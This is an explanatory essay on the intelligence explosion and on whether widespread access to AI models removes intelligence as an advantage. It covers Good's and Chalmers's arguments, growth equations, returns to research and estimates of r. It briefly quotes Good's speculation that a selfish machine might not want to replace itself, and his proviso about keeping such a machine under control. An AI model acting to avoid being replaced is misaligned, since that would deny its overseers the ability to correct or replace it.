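# The intelligence explosion, and whether shared access to AI models removes intelligence as an advantage

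## The two arguments and the terms they use

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI that improves AI makes capabilities grow at an accelerating rate. The British statistician I. J. Good described the idea in a series of papers between 1959 and 1965, and for decades people discussed it mostly on internet forums and in popular books. Economists and AI companies now study it seriously because AI systems have begun to do part of AI research. A second argument is that if everyone can use the same AI models, intelligence stops giving anyone an advantage, much as the telephone stopped being an advantage in business once every firm had one.

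### How developers make a frontier model, and who can use one

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models, whether or not its developer has released it. It is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers start with more or less arbitrary numbers and run the model on enormous amounts of text, code and images, adjusting the numbers each time so that its predictions improve slightly. They then train it further on set tasks, rewarding good answers, so that it can write software or work through a proof.

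To do this, a developer needs researchers, data, algorithms and compute, the computing power of large numbers of specialised chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates three uses of compute: training the model, running experiments to find which ideas are worth a full training run, and inference, or running a trained model to get work out of it. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, the amount of useful AI work each unit of compute yields. As a simple measure of this, the paper uses the compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Algorithmic progress cut that requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

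More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model, which can help its makers improve the algorithms further. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. They ask how strong it is, meaning how much capability the next generation gains as a result of a one-unit gain in the current model.

Most customers use a frontier model as a paid service. The weights stay on the developer's computers, and the customer sends a request and gets back an answer. The developer charges by the token, a fragment of text, and can set rules of use or cut a customer off. The leading laboratories have so far sold access to their best models to anyone in this way, but Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that they may do better to keep those models and sell only the products they build with them.

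An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Users can retrain it as they like, and the developer cannot take back their copies. Meta's Muse Spark, launched in July 2026, is closed and paid for, while its Muse Glimmer, released that August, is open. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) describes the two as nearly identical. That may overstate Glimmer's capability. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Glimmer can run on a personal computer and that the newer Muse Spark 1.2 is more powerful.

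Having a copy of a model does not give anyone the means to build a better one. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* recalls that early critics of open AI pictured it as a set of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who held them to be a frontier laboratory. Training turned out to need so much compute that most people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it. The author estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones.

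The developer's staff get access before anyone else, sometimes to models that never go on sale. This access matters most for an intelligence explosion, because the feedback loop runs inside the laboratory.

### Good's argument

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that an "explosion" would "clearly occur" once people used a good enough machine to design a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, put this more strongly. If a machine were taught how it was built and asked to design a larger and cheaper one, he wrote, there would "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science. By "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever developed, and he guessed that this would happen in 1978.

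The version that everyone quotes comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out step by step, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
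4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on down the line.
5. So once an ultraintelligent machine exists, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good does not state the fourth step, but the conclusion does not follow without it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the subject, identifies the step as implicit in his text. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations leave out that proviso, though flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* gives the whole sentence. Good's paper was more than a warning, since it opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

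Later writers mostly accept the first three steps, which rest on a definition, and dispute the word "unquestionably". The philosopher David Chalmers analyzed the argument most carefully, in *The Singularity* (2010). He first closes a small gap in it. A machine that designs better than people do can design something better than any machine people could have built. If people built that machine, it can therefore design something better than itself. Repeating this step gives a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, but the improvements might be tiny. To get from a sequence to an explosion, Chalmers must also assume that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he calls a proportionality thesis.

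He calls this the most promising place to resist the argument. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish. In his example, a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Compounded forever, those gains come to about 21 percent. Every machine in the series is better than its maker, as the argument requires, but there is no explosion. Cunningham and colleagues also single out the word "unquestionably", objecting that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input becomes a bottleneck.

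Good himself had some doubts. In 1962 he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. He also wrote that a selfish machine able to design its successor might not want to replace itself, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. An editor of the volume appended a note that some problems, such as psychical research, might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. The objection is serious, and economists now have figures that bear on it.

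### Four claims under one name

People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun may only be defining the term differently. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from 28 publications, from Good's 1965 paper to June 2026, and finds that most of the terms appear only once. The definitions conflate at least four claims: that AI contributes to AI research, that AI does all of it, that progress speeds up without more people or chips, and that the outcome is far beyond human ability. Any of the first three can be true without the fourth.

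AI already contributes to AI research. AI programs have found faster ways to multiply matrices, the basic operation of a neural network, and AI now helps write the code for new AI systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for all of this, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains fade. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who use the term for any feedback at all. In this broad and convenient sense, recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to make better AI systems, whether or not progress accelerates. Using the term this way claims little, because almost any technology in history has contributed to its own improvement, as Cunningham and colleagues observe.

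Others reserve the term for full automation. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic used it to mean a system that could design and develop its own successor with no human help, and said that nobody had built one yet. In his newsletter that month, Clark used the term more broadly, for both this "maximalist" version and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories that might already be under way.

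Even "full automation" covers a wide range. The lowest bar in Cunningham's collection is Ajeya Cotra's "adequacy", the point when machines can first keep a field going without people, "painstakingly limping along". At the other end, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden have in mind AI that could replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which on paper is 900 times the research labour. A laboratory might pass the first bar long before it came near the second. Cunningham and colleagues pick a point in between, where AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. They call it "automatability" because a company could reach that point and still employ people, out of habit or because regulators insist.

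Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power do not grow. It is distinct from the full automation of research, and either could happen without the other. AI might do all the research in a laboratory and still make slower progress each year, because each discovery is harder than the last. Human researchers with very good tools might see progress speed up while they still do the parts that the tools cannot. A software intelligence explosion is acceleration driven by better algorithms alone, with a fixed stock of chips.

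In the strict mathematical sense that Cunningham and colleagues adopt, an "intelligence explosion" means that capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. This is a much stronger condition than Good's in 1962. It describes a feature of certain equations, not a forecast, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects the real process to reach infinity. The more useful meaning is accelerating growth for some period, without specifying how long.

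It also leaves open where the period ends, which is the subject of the last of the four claims. In a reply to his commentators, Chalmers included the endpoint in his definition of an intelligence explosion, which he described as a rapid increase to superintelligence. His original paper had suggested that superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. But an acceleration can stop well short of that level, and steady progress without acceleration could reach it given enough time.

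Chalmers points out that the loop needs only one self-amplifying capacity, such as programming skill, and that other capacities will grow only as far as they are correlated with it. Scientific ability might follow closely, but wisdom might not. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which serve AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Some economists instead define the event by its effects. William Nordhaus set the threshold for a "singularity" at economic growth above 20 percent a year, and Davidson, in 2021, set the threshold for "explosive growth" at more than 30 percent. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen in a laboratory without economic growth reaching either threshold, at least for a while.

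### The argument from shared access

The other argument is that everyone can get the same AI models, or nearly the same ones. Rivals cannot get ahead of one another with something they all have, so intelligence stops being an advantage, however valuable it is.

"Advantage" here means being better placed than a rival, not being better off than before. Nobody who makes the argument denies that AI will make people better off. In *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, David Wingate, Barclay Burns and Jay Barney apply the argument to business. They expect AI to transform whole economies, but they argue that a technology open to all "may move the market as a whole but will not uniquely advantage anyone".

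In politics the argument is more of a hope, or a programme. Its advocates want to spread AI widely so that nobody can dominate. When Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in 2015, Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few, and Altman wanted AI "made freely available to everyone" rather than one entity "a million times more powerful than any human", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar case in an August 2026 essay reported by Chan and Ortutay. He wrote that if laboratories that build for companies and governments take the lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals". In 1962, by contrast, Good thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

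Both arguments depend on the size of the gap between whoever has the best model and everyone else. If Good was right, that gap could outweigh every other advantage a company or a country has. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If the advocates of shared access are right, the gap stays too small to matter, though even they do not always expect it to vanish. In 2024, TIME reported, Zuckerberg argued that if everyone had "similar generations of models", institutions with more compute could keep bad actors with less compute in check. Those institutions would still have an advantage because they had more chips.

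The two conclusions can both be true, since the first is about how fast the best models improve and the second is about how many people have access to models nearly as good. A developer that released each new model to everyone on the day it finished training could in principle set off an intelligence explosion without anyone getting ahead. But a follower who gets each model six months late is behind by whatever progress the frontier made in those six months, and in an explosion that amount keeps growing.

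## Does AI that builds AI improve exponentially?

How far a leader pulls ahead in six months depends on the shape of its growth curve, and a feedback loop alone does not determine that shape. Chalmers's series of ever smaller gains is a feedback loop too, and it soon levels off. What matters is how strongly the current level of AI affects the speed of further improvement. A common way to write this down is

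dA/dt = k·A^p

A is some measure of how good the AI is, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent p sets the strength of the feedback, so doubling A multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^p.

If p is 0, better AI does not speed up research, and A rises in a straight line. If p is one half, A rises with the square of time, and any exponential curve eventually overtakes it. If p is 1, the speed of improvement is proportional to A, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The equation then gives an infinite value for A at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

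Exponential growth therefore requires p to be exactly 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge. If p is 0.999, A grows roughly as time to the thousandth power and eventually falls behind any exponential. If p is 1.001, A reaches infinity in a finite time. Over any period that people could observe, though, both curves would look exponential.

Growth with p above 1 has happened before, at least for a while. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the past million years the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to p = 2. Population growth then slowed in the late twentieth century instead of continuing toward infinity.

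### Where the exponent comes from

To say anything about AI research in particular, a model has to explain what p consists of. Several recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

In this setting, A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The other two symbols represent two ways in which research produces less than its funders expect.

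The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers' efforts add up when they work at the same time. Jones assumed it is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 52 percent.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ·L^λ·A^(−β). With β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts that rate by about 29 percent if the number of researchers stays the same. A fixed research staff therefore cannot sustain even exponential growth. In Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially only because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, has too.

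Long-run efficiency growth depends on the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that if research labour grows at a steady percentage rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast, so each doubling of cumulative research effort brings r doublings of efficiency. For example, if r = 1.2 and the research workforce grows 10 percent a year, efficiency eventually grows 12 percent a year.

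None of this is a feedback loop yet, because the researchers are human and better algorithms do not make more of them. The loop closes when AI can do their work. Research labour then depends on how many AI researchers a laboratory can run, which is its compute multiplied by the efficiency with which it uses that compute:

L = C·A

If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Models of a software intelligence explosion hold C fixed. Putting C·A in place of L in Jones's equation gives

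dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, this has the same form as the first equation, with p equal to 1 + λ − β. So p exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which is when r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research labour, and when r is above 1, doubling the research labour produces more than one further doubling of efficiency. When r is below 1, it produces less than one, and progress slows even though AI does all the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) bases its main argument on this comparison between the feedback loop and diminishing returns.

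Here r means the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses r for the exponent called p here. The ratio and the exponent pass 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1.

The condition also covers only one feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors at once, where progress in one raises the productivity of research in the others and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if all these loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. So even if r for software were below 1, feedback from better chips and more research spending could still cause an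 explosion, though it would not be a software intelligence explosion.

### Ten doublings

An r above 1 does not by itself make progress very fast. For example, suppose that AI does all the research, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and λ is 0.6. By the equation above, each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024.

| β | r | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
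|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.4 months | about 90 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 31 months | about 200 months |

The top row meets the mathematical definition of an intelligence explosion because efficiency becomes infinite on a definite date. That date is nearly 15 years away, and after seven and a half years each doubling still takes about six months. The process in the bottom row keeps slowing down, but it also reaches a thousandfold improvement, in less than 17 years. Raising r to 3 by cutting β to 0.2 reduces the total time for ten doublings only to 46 months.

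The ratio r also does not determine the speed by itself. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is again 1.2, but ten doublings take 103 months instead of 90. The ratio determines which side of the borderline a process is on. The speed depends on the difference between λ and β, which determines how quickly successive doublings shorten or lengthen, and on the length of the first doubling, to which the total time is proportional.

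The three paths are also hard to tell apart early on. The third doubling ends after about 34 months in the fastest case, 36 months in the exponential case and 40 months in the slowest. Measurements of AI progress are noisy enough to hide differences of that size. Ord argues that without a strong assumption about the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion, because later returns may be better or worse than those so far. He would still count measured returns above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion.

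The example leaves out the moment when AI first takes over the research, which may be the most dramatic. L then changes from the number of human researchers to C·A, which could be far larger. Forethought expects a laboratory to be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. With λ = 0.6, a hundredfold jump in labour would immediately make progress about 16 times as fast. A doubling time of 12 months would fall to about three weeks. Even with r = 0.8, the next ten doublings would take less than 13 months, although the tenth would take about two months.

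This jump happens once and needs no particular value of r. It could make AI improve enormously within a year, even as progress steadily slows. That might reasonably be called an explosion, but it would not be self-sustaining acceleration. Ord makes a similar point about a simple tenfold speedup, which he thinks could be dangerous even though it would only fit a decade of human-only progress into each year, without changing the shape of the curve.

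The weakest part of the estimate of 16 is its assumption that λ stays at 0.6 however large the workforce gets. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the standard models all assume a constant λ. If doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, then enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in any length of time. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, build it and test it before they can start on the next. AI research has the same problem, since many experiments have steps that must wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers are also useful only if they can avoid duplicating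 each other's work.

Trammell therefore adds to the model the technology that lets many researchers work usefully at once, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of research labour grows, the usual result stands. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology under study, an explosion happens more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. In his model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed compute, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. He thinks automation will probably still produce an explosion, and says researchers have barely studied how fast this coordinating technology improves. They could measure this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research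 problem for a fixed period.

Solomonoff (1985) suggested that machines might do better than human teams here. In an afterthought to *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, he argued that making a machine n times as large would multiply its scientific output by much more than n, which would put λ above 1. Scientists have to share their ideas through speech, which carries little information, whereas every part of a large machine could have rapid access to every other part "in all conceivable detail". He offered no measurements, and present systems run as many separate copies, which makes them more like a crowd of scientists than the single large machine he described. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

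### Why the length of a generation matters

In all the equations so far, improvement is continuous, but AI laboratories work in steps. They train a model, use it for research, and use the results to build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations and nuclear chain reactions. His main result is that generation time determines whether growth can have a vertical asymptote.

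Suppose p = 2, k = 1, A starts at 1, and time is measured in generations. In the continuous equation, A reaches infinity at the end of the first generation. If A instead grows in steps, each generation adds A² to A, so A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is faster than exponential growth, but A never reaches infinity, because each step adds a finite amount and only finitely many steps fit into any finite stretch of time. Stronger feedback would make A larger, but still finite.

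To reach infinity by some date, the process must complete infinitely many generations before then, so the generations must keep getting shorter. Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. Suppose that AI does all the work of improving computers, and that the first doubling of computer speed takes 2 years. The digital researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. In this model, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4 years.

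Solomonoff's own version is more complicated and includes money. He assumed that the human computer science community halves the cost of computing every four years. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, halving the cost takes two years. As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more artificial researchers, who make it cheaper still. If a laboratory spends enough each year to buy as many artificial researchers as there are human ones, at starting prices, his equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. At a tenth of that spending they take 11.11 years, and at a hundredth, 21.51 years.

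In Jones's terms, Solomonoff set λ to 1 and β to 0, meaning that research effort adds up perfectly and ideas never get harder to find. This is why his model explodes at every level of spending. But Ord notes that chipmakers have needed ever more researchers to keep up the same rate of improvement. Solomonoff knew that his equations would fail at some point, and warned that infinities like this in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He also said that his faith in continued cost reductions rested on past performance. But he thought it very likely that the artificial community would grow at least a hundredfold before the equations failed.

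For infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough. If the first generation takes 12 months, the second a half of that, the third a third and the fourth a quarter, ten generations take about 35 months and a thousand take about 90. The total grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many generations have passed. If the second instead takes a quarter of 12 months, the third a ninth and the fourth a sixteenth, infinitely many generations take less than 20 months in total. A small difference in how fast the times shrink separates the two cases, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had already found this border in a model of his own in 2003.

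By Ord's theorem, growth in discrete generations has a vertical asymptote if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without limit over the generations. A loop that squares A each generation therefore has no asymptote if its generations shorten too slowly. A loop that adds less and less to A each generation can still have one if its generations shorten fast enough and the additions have no finite sum.

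Doubling time can fall to nearly zero while generation time stays constant. In the sequence from 1 to 3,263,442, the last generation alone contains nearly 11 doublings. A growth rate that rises every month also doesn't imply a vertical asymptote, where growth reaches infinity on a finite date. If AI improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on, it would eventually outgrow every exponential but still be finite on every future date.

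Training each new AI system could take months, which Forethought names as one of two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms also speed up training runs and experiments, so the loop of AI building AI could keep getting faster. That is possible, but a laboratory can also use the more efficient algorithms to train a larger and more capable model, as AI companies often do, and then the training run takes as long as before. Ord expects any shortening of the time between generations to stop at some point. He notes that AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but improving how the model is trained takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking equipment takes decades. The steps that AI can repeat quickly make up too little of the whole process to cause an explosion on their own.

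If he is right, progress will likely start out exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generations will get shorter and the growth rate will climb, until generation time reaches its minimum. If each generation still improves on the last by the same percentage, growth will then become exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it approaches some ceiling and levels off. Even with a minimum of a few weeks, large gains per generation would allow more change in a year than most institutions could follow.

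### What the models measure

In models built on Jones's equation, A is efficiency, and setting L = C·A means treating a doubling of a system's efficiency as a doubling of the number of researchers, with no change in their ability. The 1,024-fold gain in the worked example therefore means about a thousand copies of an AI researcher instead of one, rather than a researcher who is a thousand times as intelligent. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound on what might happen, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and the fastest route presumably combines the two.

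Modellers settle for efficiency because it is easier to measure, for instance by the compute needed to match GPT-2. But Erdil and colleagues warn that a single number can't fully describe efficiency. A new method may save far more compute on large problems than on small ones, or let a model pass a narrow test with little compute while a broad one still takes a lot. New capabilities are even harder to measure. Forethought gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting GPT-3.5 for conversation and giving it a simple interface. This was clearly progress, but nobody knows how many doublings to count it as.

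Researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence itself, and they disagree about what it is. Many treat it as the range of tasks a system can do, while the AI researcher François Chollet argues that it is how efficiently a system learns new ones. Even if researchers agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide what numbers to assign to the ranks.

Whether AI that builds AI improves exponentially depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, and there is no obvious choice of scale. In chess, Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points each decade, its rating rises in a straight line while its odds grow exponentially. To make Jones's equation usable, Erdil and colleagues suggest picking the scale on which exponentially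 growing research inputs eventually produce exponentially growing results. That scale may have little to do with what people mean by intelligence.

A vertical asymptote is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If A goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm, and switching between strength and Elo points would not remove the asymptote, though switching to a scale with a maximum could. Ord gives the example of a system whose average time between mistakes goes to infinity. A graph of that time would show a singularity, but the system would only have become perfectly reliable at a certain kind of task. He says METR's time horizon, a popular measure that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, could likewise become infinite while models still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

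Efficiency might mislead in the same way. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord suggests that performance might level off on problems without a clean way to grade answers, however much computing power a system has. Efficiency could then quickly approach its limit while systems barely improved at judging which research questions are worth asking.

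## Diminishing returns to AI research

Whether r is above 1 depends on how quickly researchers run out of easier improvements. They can find each idea only once and tend to find the easy ones first, so the next gain of the same size takes more work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already made. They removed duplicated text from web training data, and they corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

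The best-known evidence of diminishing returns across research as a whole comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors that fit on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Research productivity also fell in crops and medicine, and across the American economy it halved about every 13 years.

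Research productivity can fall even when r is above 1. Chip density doubled about 21 times over a period in which research effort doubled a little more than four times, so r for chips was about 5. A similar calculation for the whole American economy gives an r of roughly a third. Research productivity fell in both cases. But if chips had been doing the research on chips, an r of 5 would have been more than enough for an explosion, while with an r of a third, progress would have kept slowing.

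Some of the measured decline in research productivity may come from a fall in the average ability of researchers. Ekerdt's *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* argues that the American research sector drew in less able people as it expanded. Using data from 1960 to 2021, the paper estimates that this lowered average ability by 37 to 53 percent, and that correcting for it shrinks the decline in productivity by the same proportion. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, so a workforce of AI researchers could grow without this loss. People disagree about what caused the rest of the decline. According to Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, many economists think discoveries have become harder to make, while the White House science office appears to blame problems at funding agencies and universities. If the office is right, we can infer little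 about AI laboratories from the decline.

In AI research itself, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the one before. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports their conclusion that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with chips, the evidence doesn't show whether this is happening slowly enough for r to exceed 1.

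### Felten's chess analogy

In a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten suggested that returns might fall much more steeply. He pointed to computer chess, where for more than 30 years computing power grew exponentially and algorithms improved at a similar rate, but the programs' ratings rose in a straight line. Each doubling of the inputs added about the same number of rating points.

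Felten asked what would happen if designing better machines were like this. The speed of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, here called I:

dI/dt = k·log(I)

Each doubling of intelligence would add a fixed amount to the speed of improvement instead of multiplying it. For example, suppose intelligence starts at 4 and grows each year by its logarithm to base 2. At first it gains 2 points a year, or 50 percent. At 1,024 it gains 10 points a year, or about 1 percent. Getting there takes about 123 years, whereas exponential growth at the starting rate would take about 11. In the long run, intelligence at time T grows like T·log(T), only slightly faster than linearly.

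Felten found it "very plausible" that machine design works this way, based on what he knew about how the difficulty of problems grows, but he did not claim to know that it does. He used the possibility to challenge Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and thought that people who predict one have to explain why returns would not diminish like this.

The analogy depends heavily on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. An extra 120 points doubles a player's expected odds. If each doubling of computing power added 120 points, ratings would still rise in a straight line, but the odds would rise in proportion to computing power. If the ability to design machines is more like the odds than the rating, the same chess data would fit exponential growth. At 60 points per doubling, p would be one half, which is too low for exponential growth but well above what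 Felten's equation implies.

Felten also doubted that exponential growth would change people's lives explosively. Computing power grew by about 60 percent a year for decades, to some ten billion times its starting level, but society changed gradually because people had to find ways to turn computing into things they valued. This is a good reason to expect the effects of better AI to lag behind the AI itself, but a weaker reason to expect AI to improve slowly, since the feedback loop only requires AI to be useful for AI research.

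### How researchers estimate r

Chess researchers can avoid the choice between ratings and odds by asking how much computing power a better program saves. Measured this way, chess software has an r of about 0.83. That is below 1, but much closer to it than Felten's equation would suggest. The calculation divides the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, by the growth rate of research input, g_R:

r = g_A / g_R

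If efficiency and research input both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research input triples, r is 2.1, because a tenfold increase contains 2.1 times as many doublings as a threefold one. The formula works only while efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, so it becomes less reliable if AI changes the pace of research.

Research input is harder to measure than efficiency because laboratories combine people, experiments and AI models. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of these inputs, weighting each by its share of laboratory spending. If a laboratory has chosen the cheapest mix of inputs, a 1 percent increase in the amount of an input that takes up a third of its budget raises research effort by about a third of a percent.

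Erdil and colleagues used historical data to estimate r for computer chess. In Forethought's study of the software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a range for r for AI software as a whole.

| Domain | Estimated r | If AI did all the research on fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | about 0.83 | progress would slow down |
| Computer vision | about 1.2 to 1.3 | progress would accelerate |
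| Language models | about 1.9 | progress would accelerate faster |
| AI software as a whole (Eth and Davidson) | 1 to 4 | anything from exponential growth to strong acceleration |

Other recent estimates are close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, and Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07.

One reason for the differences is that some fields have improved much faster than others. In measurements collected by Eth and Davidson, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, it halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. For the video game Dota, it halved every 25 days over a shorter period. Outside AI, close to half of the algorithm families in one study had barely improved in several decades, at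 least on large problems.

Estimates for the same kind of system can also disagree because they count different improvements. The 8-month figure for language models excludes gains from what developers do after the main training run, such as teaching a model to follow instructions or giving it tools. In particular areas, a single technique of this kind has often improved a model as much as using five times the training compute would. The cost of running a language model of a given quality fell faster, halving about every 3.6 months, but that includes the effects of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a figure between the two, 6 months. They also think new capabilities may have contributed more to progress than efficiency has, in which case an r based on efficiency alone is too low.

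The estimate of r depends just as much on the choice of research input. Eth and Davidson counted the human researchers in the field. Cunningham and colleagues also included the compute that laboratories use for experiments. That compute and the laboratories' staff have both been growing roughly threefold a year. If the number of researchers in the whole field grows more slowly than that, counting only researchers attributes to them discoveries that also needed far more experiments, and the estimate of r is higher.

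These choices can change r substantially. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of annual efficiency growth from 1.5-fold, for training small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of making a model. They also report that the staff of leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year. Combining the slowest efficiency growth with the fastest staff growth gives an r of about 0.4, and the opposite combination gives about 3.3. Published estimates for different domains differ by no more than this, so the evidence does not establish that chess has fundamentally lower returns than language models.

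### What past progress cannot show

More precise measurements would still come from a period in which researchers, experiments and training runs all grew together, rather than one in which the stock of chips was fixed. Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress by attributing to better algorithms any improvement that larger training runs do not explain. This method works only if a better algorithm helps equally at every scale.

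Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show why this difference between large and small models matters. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, and suppose that capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms then help until A reaches T. Beyond that point, capability stays at T² until someone adds more compute. If T had always been greater than A, nobody could have seen this ceiling in the data.

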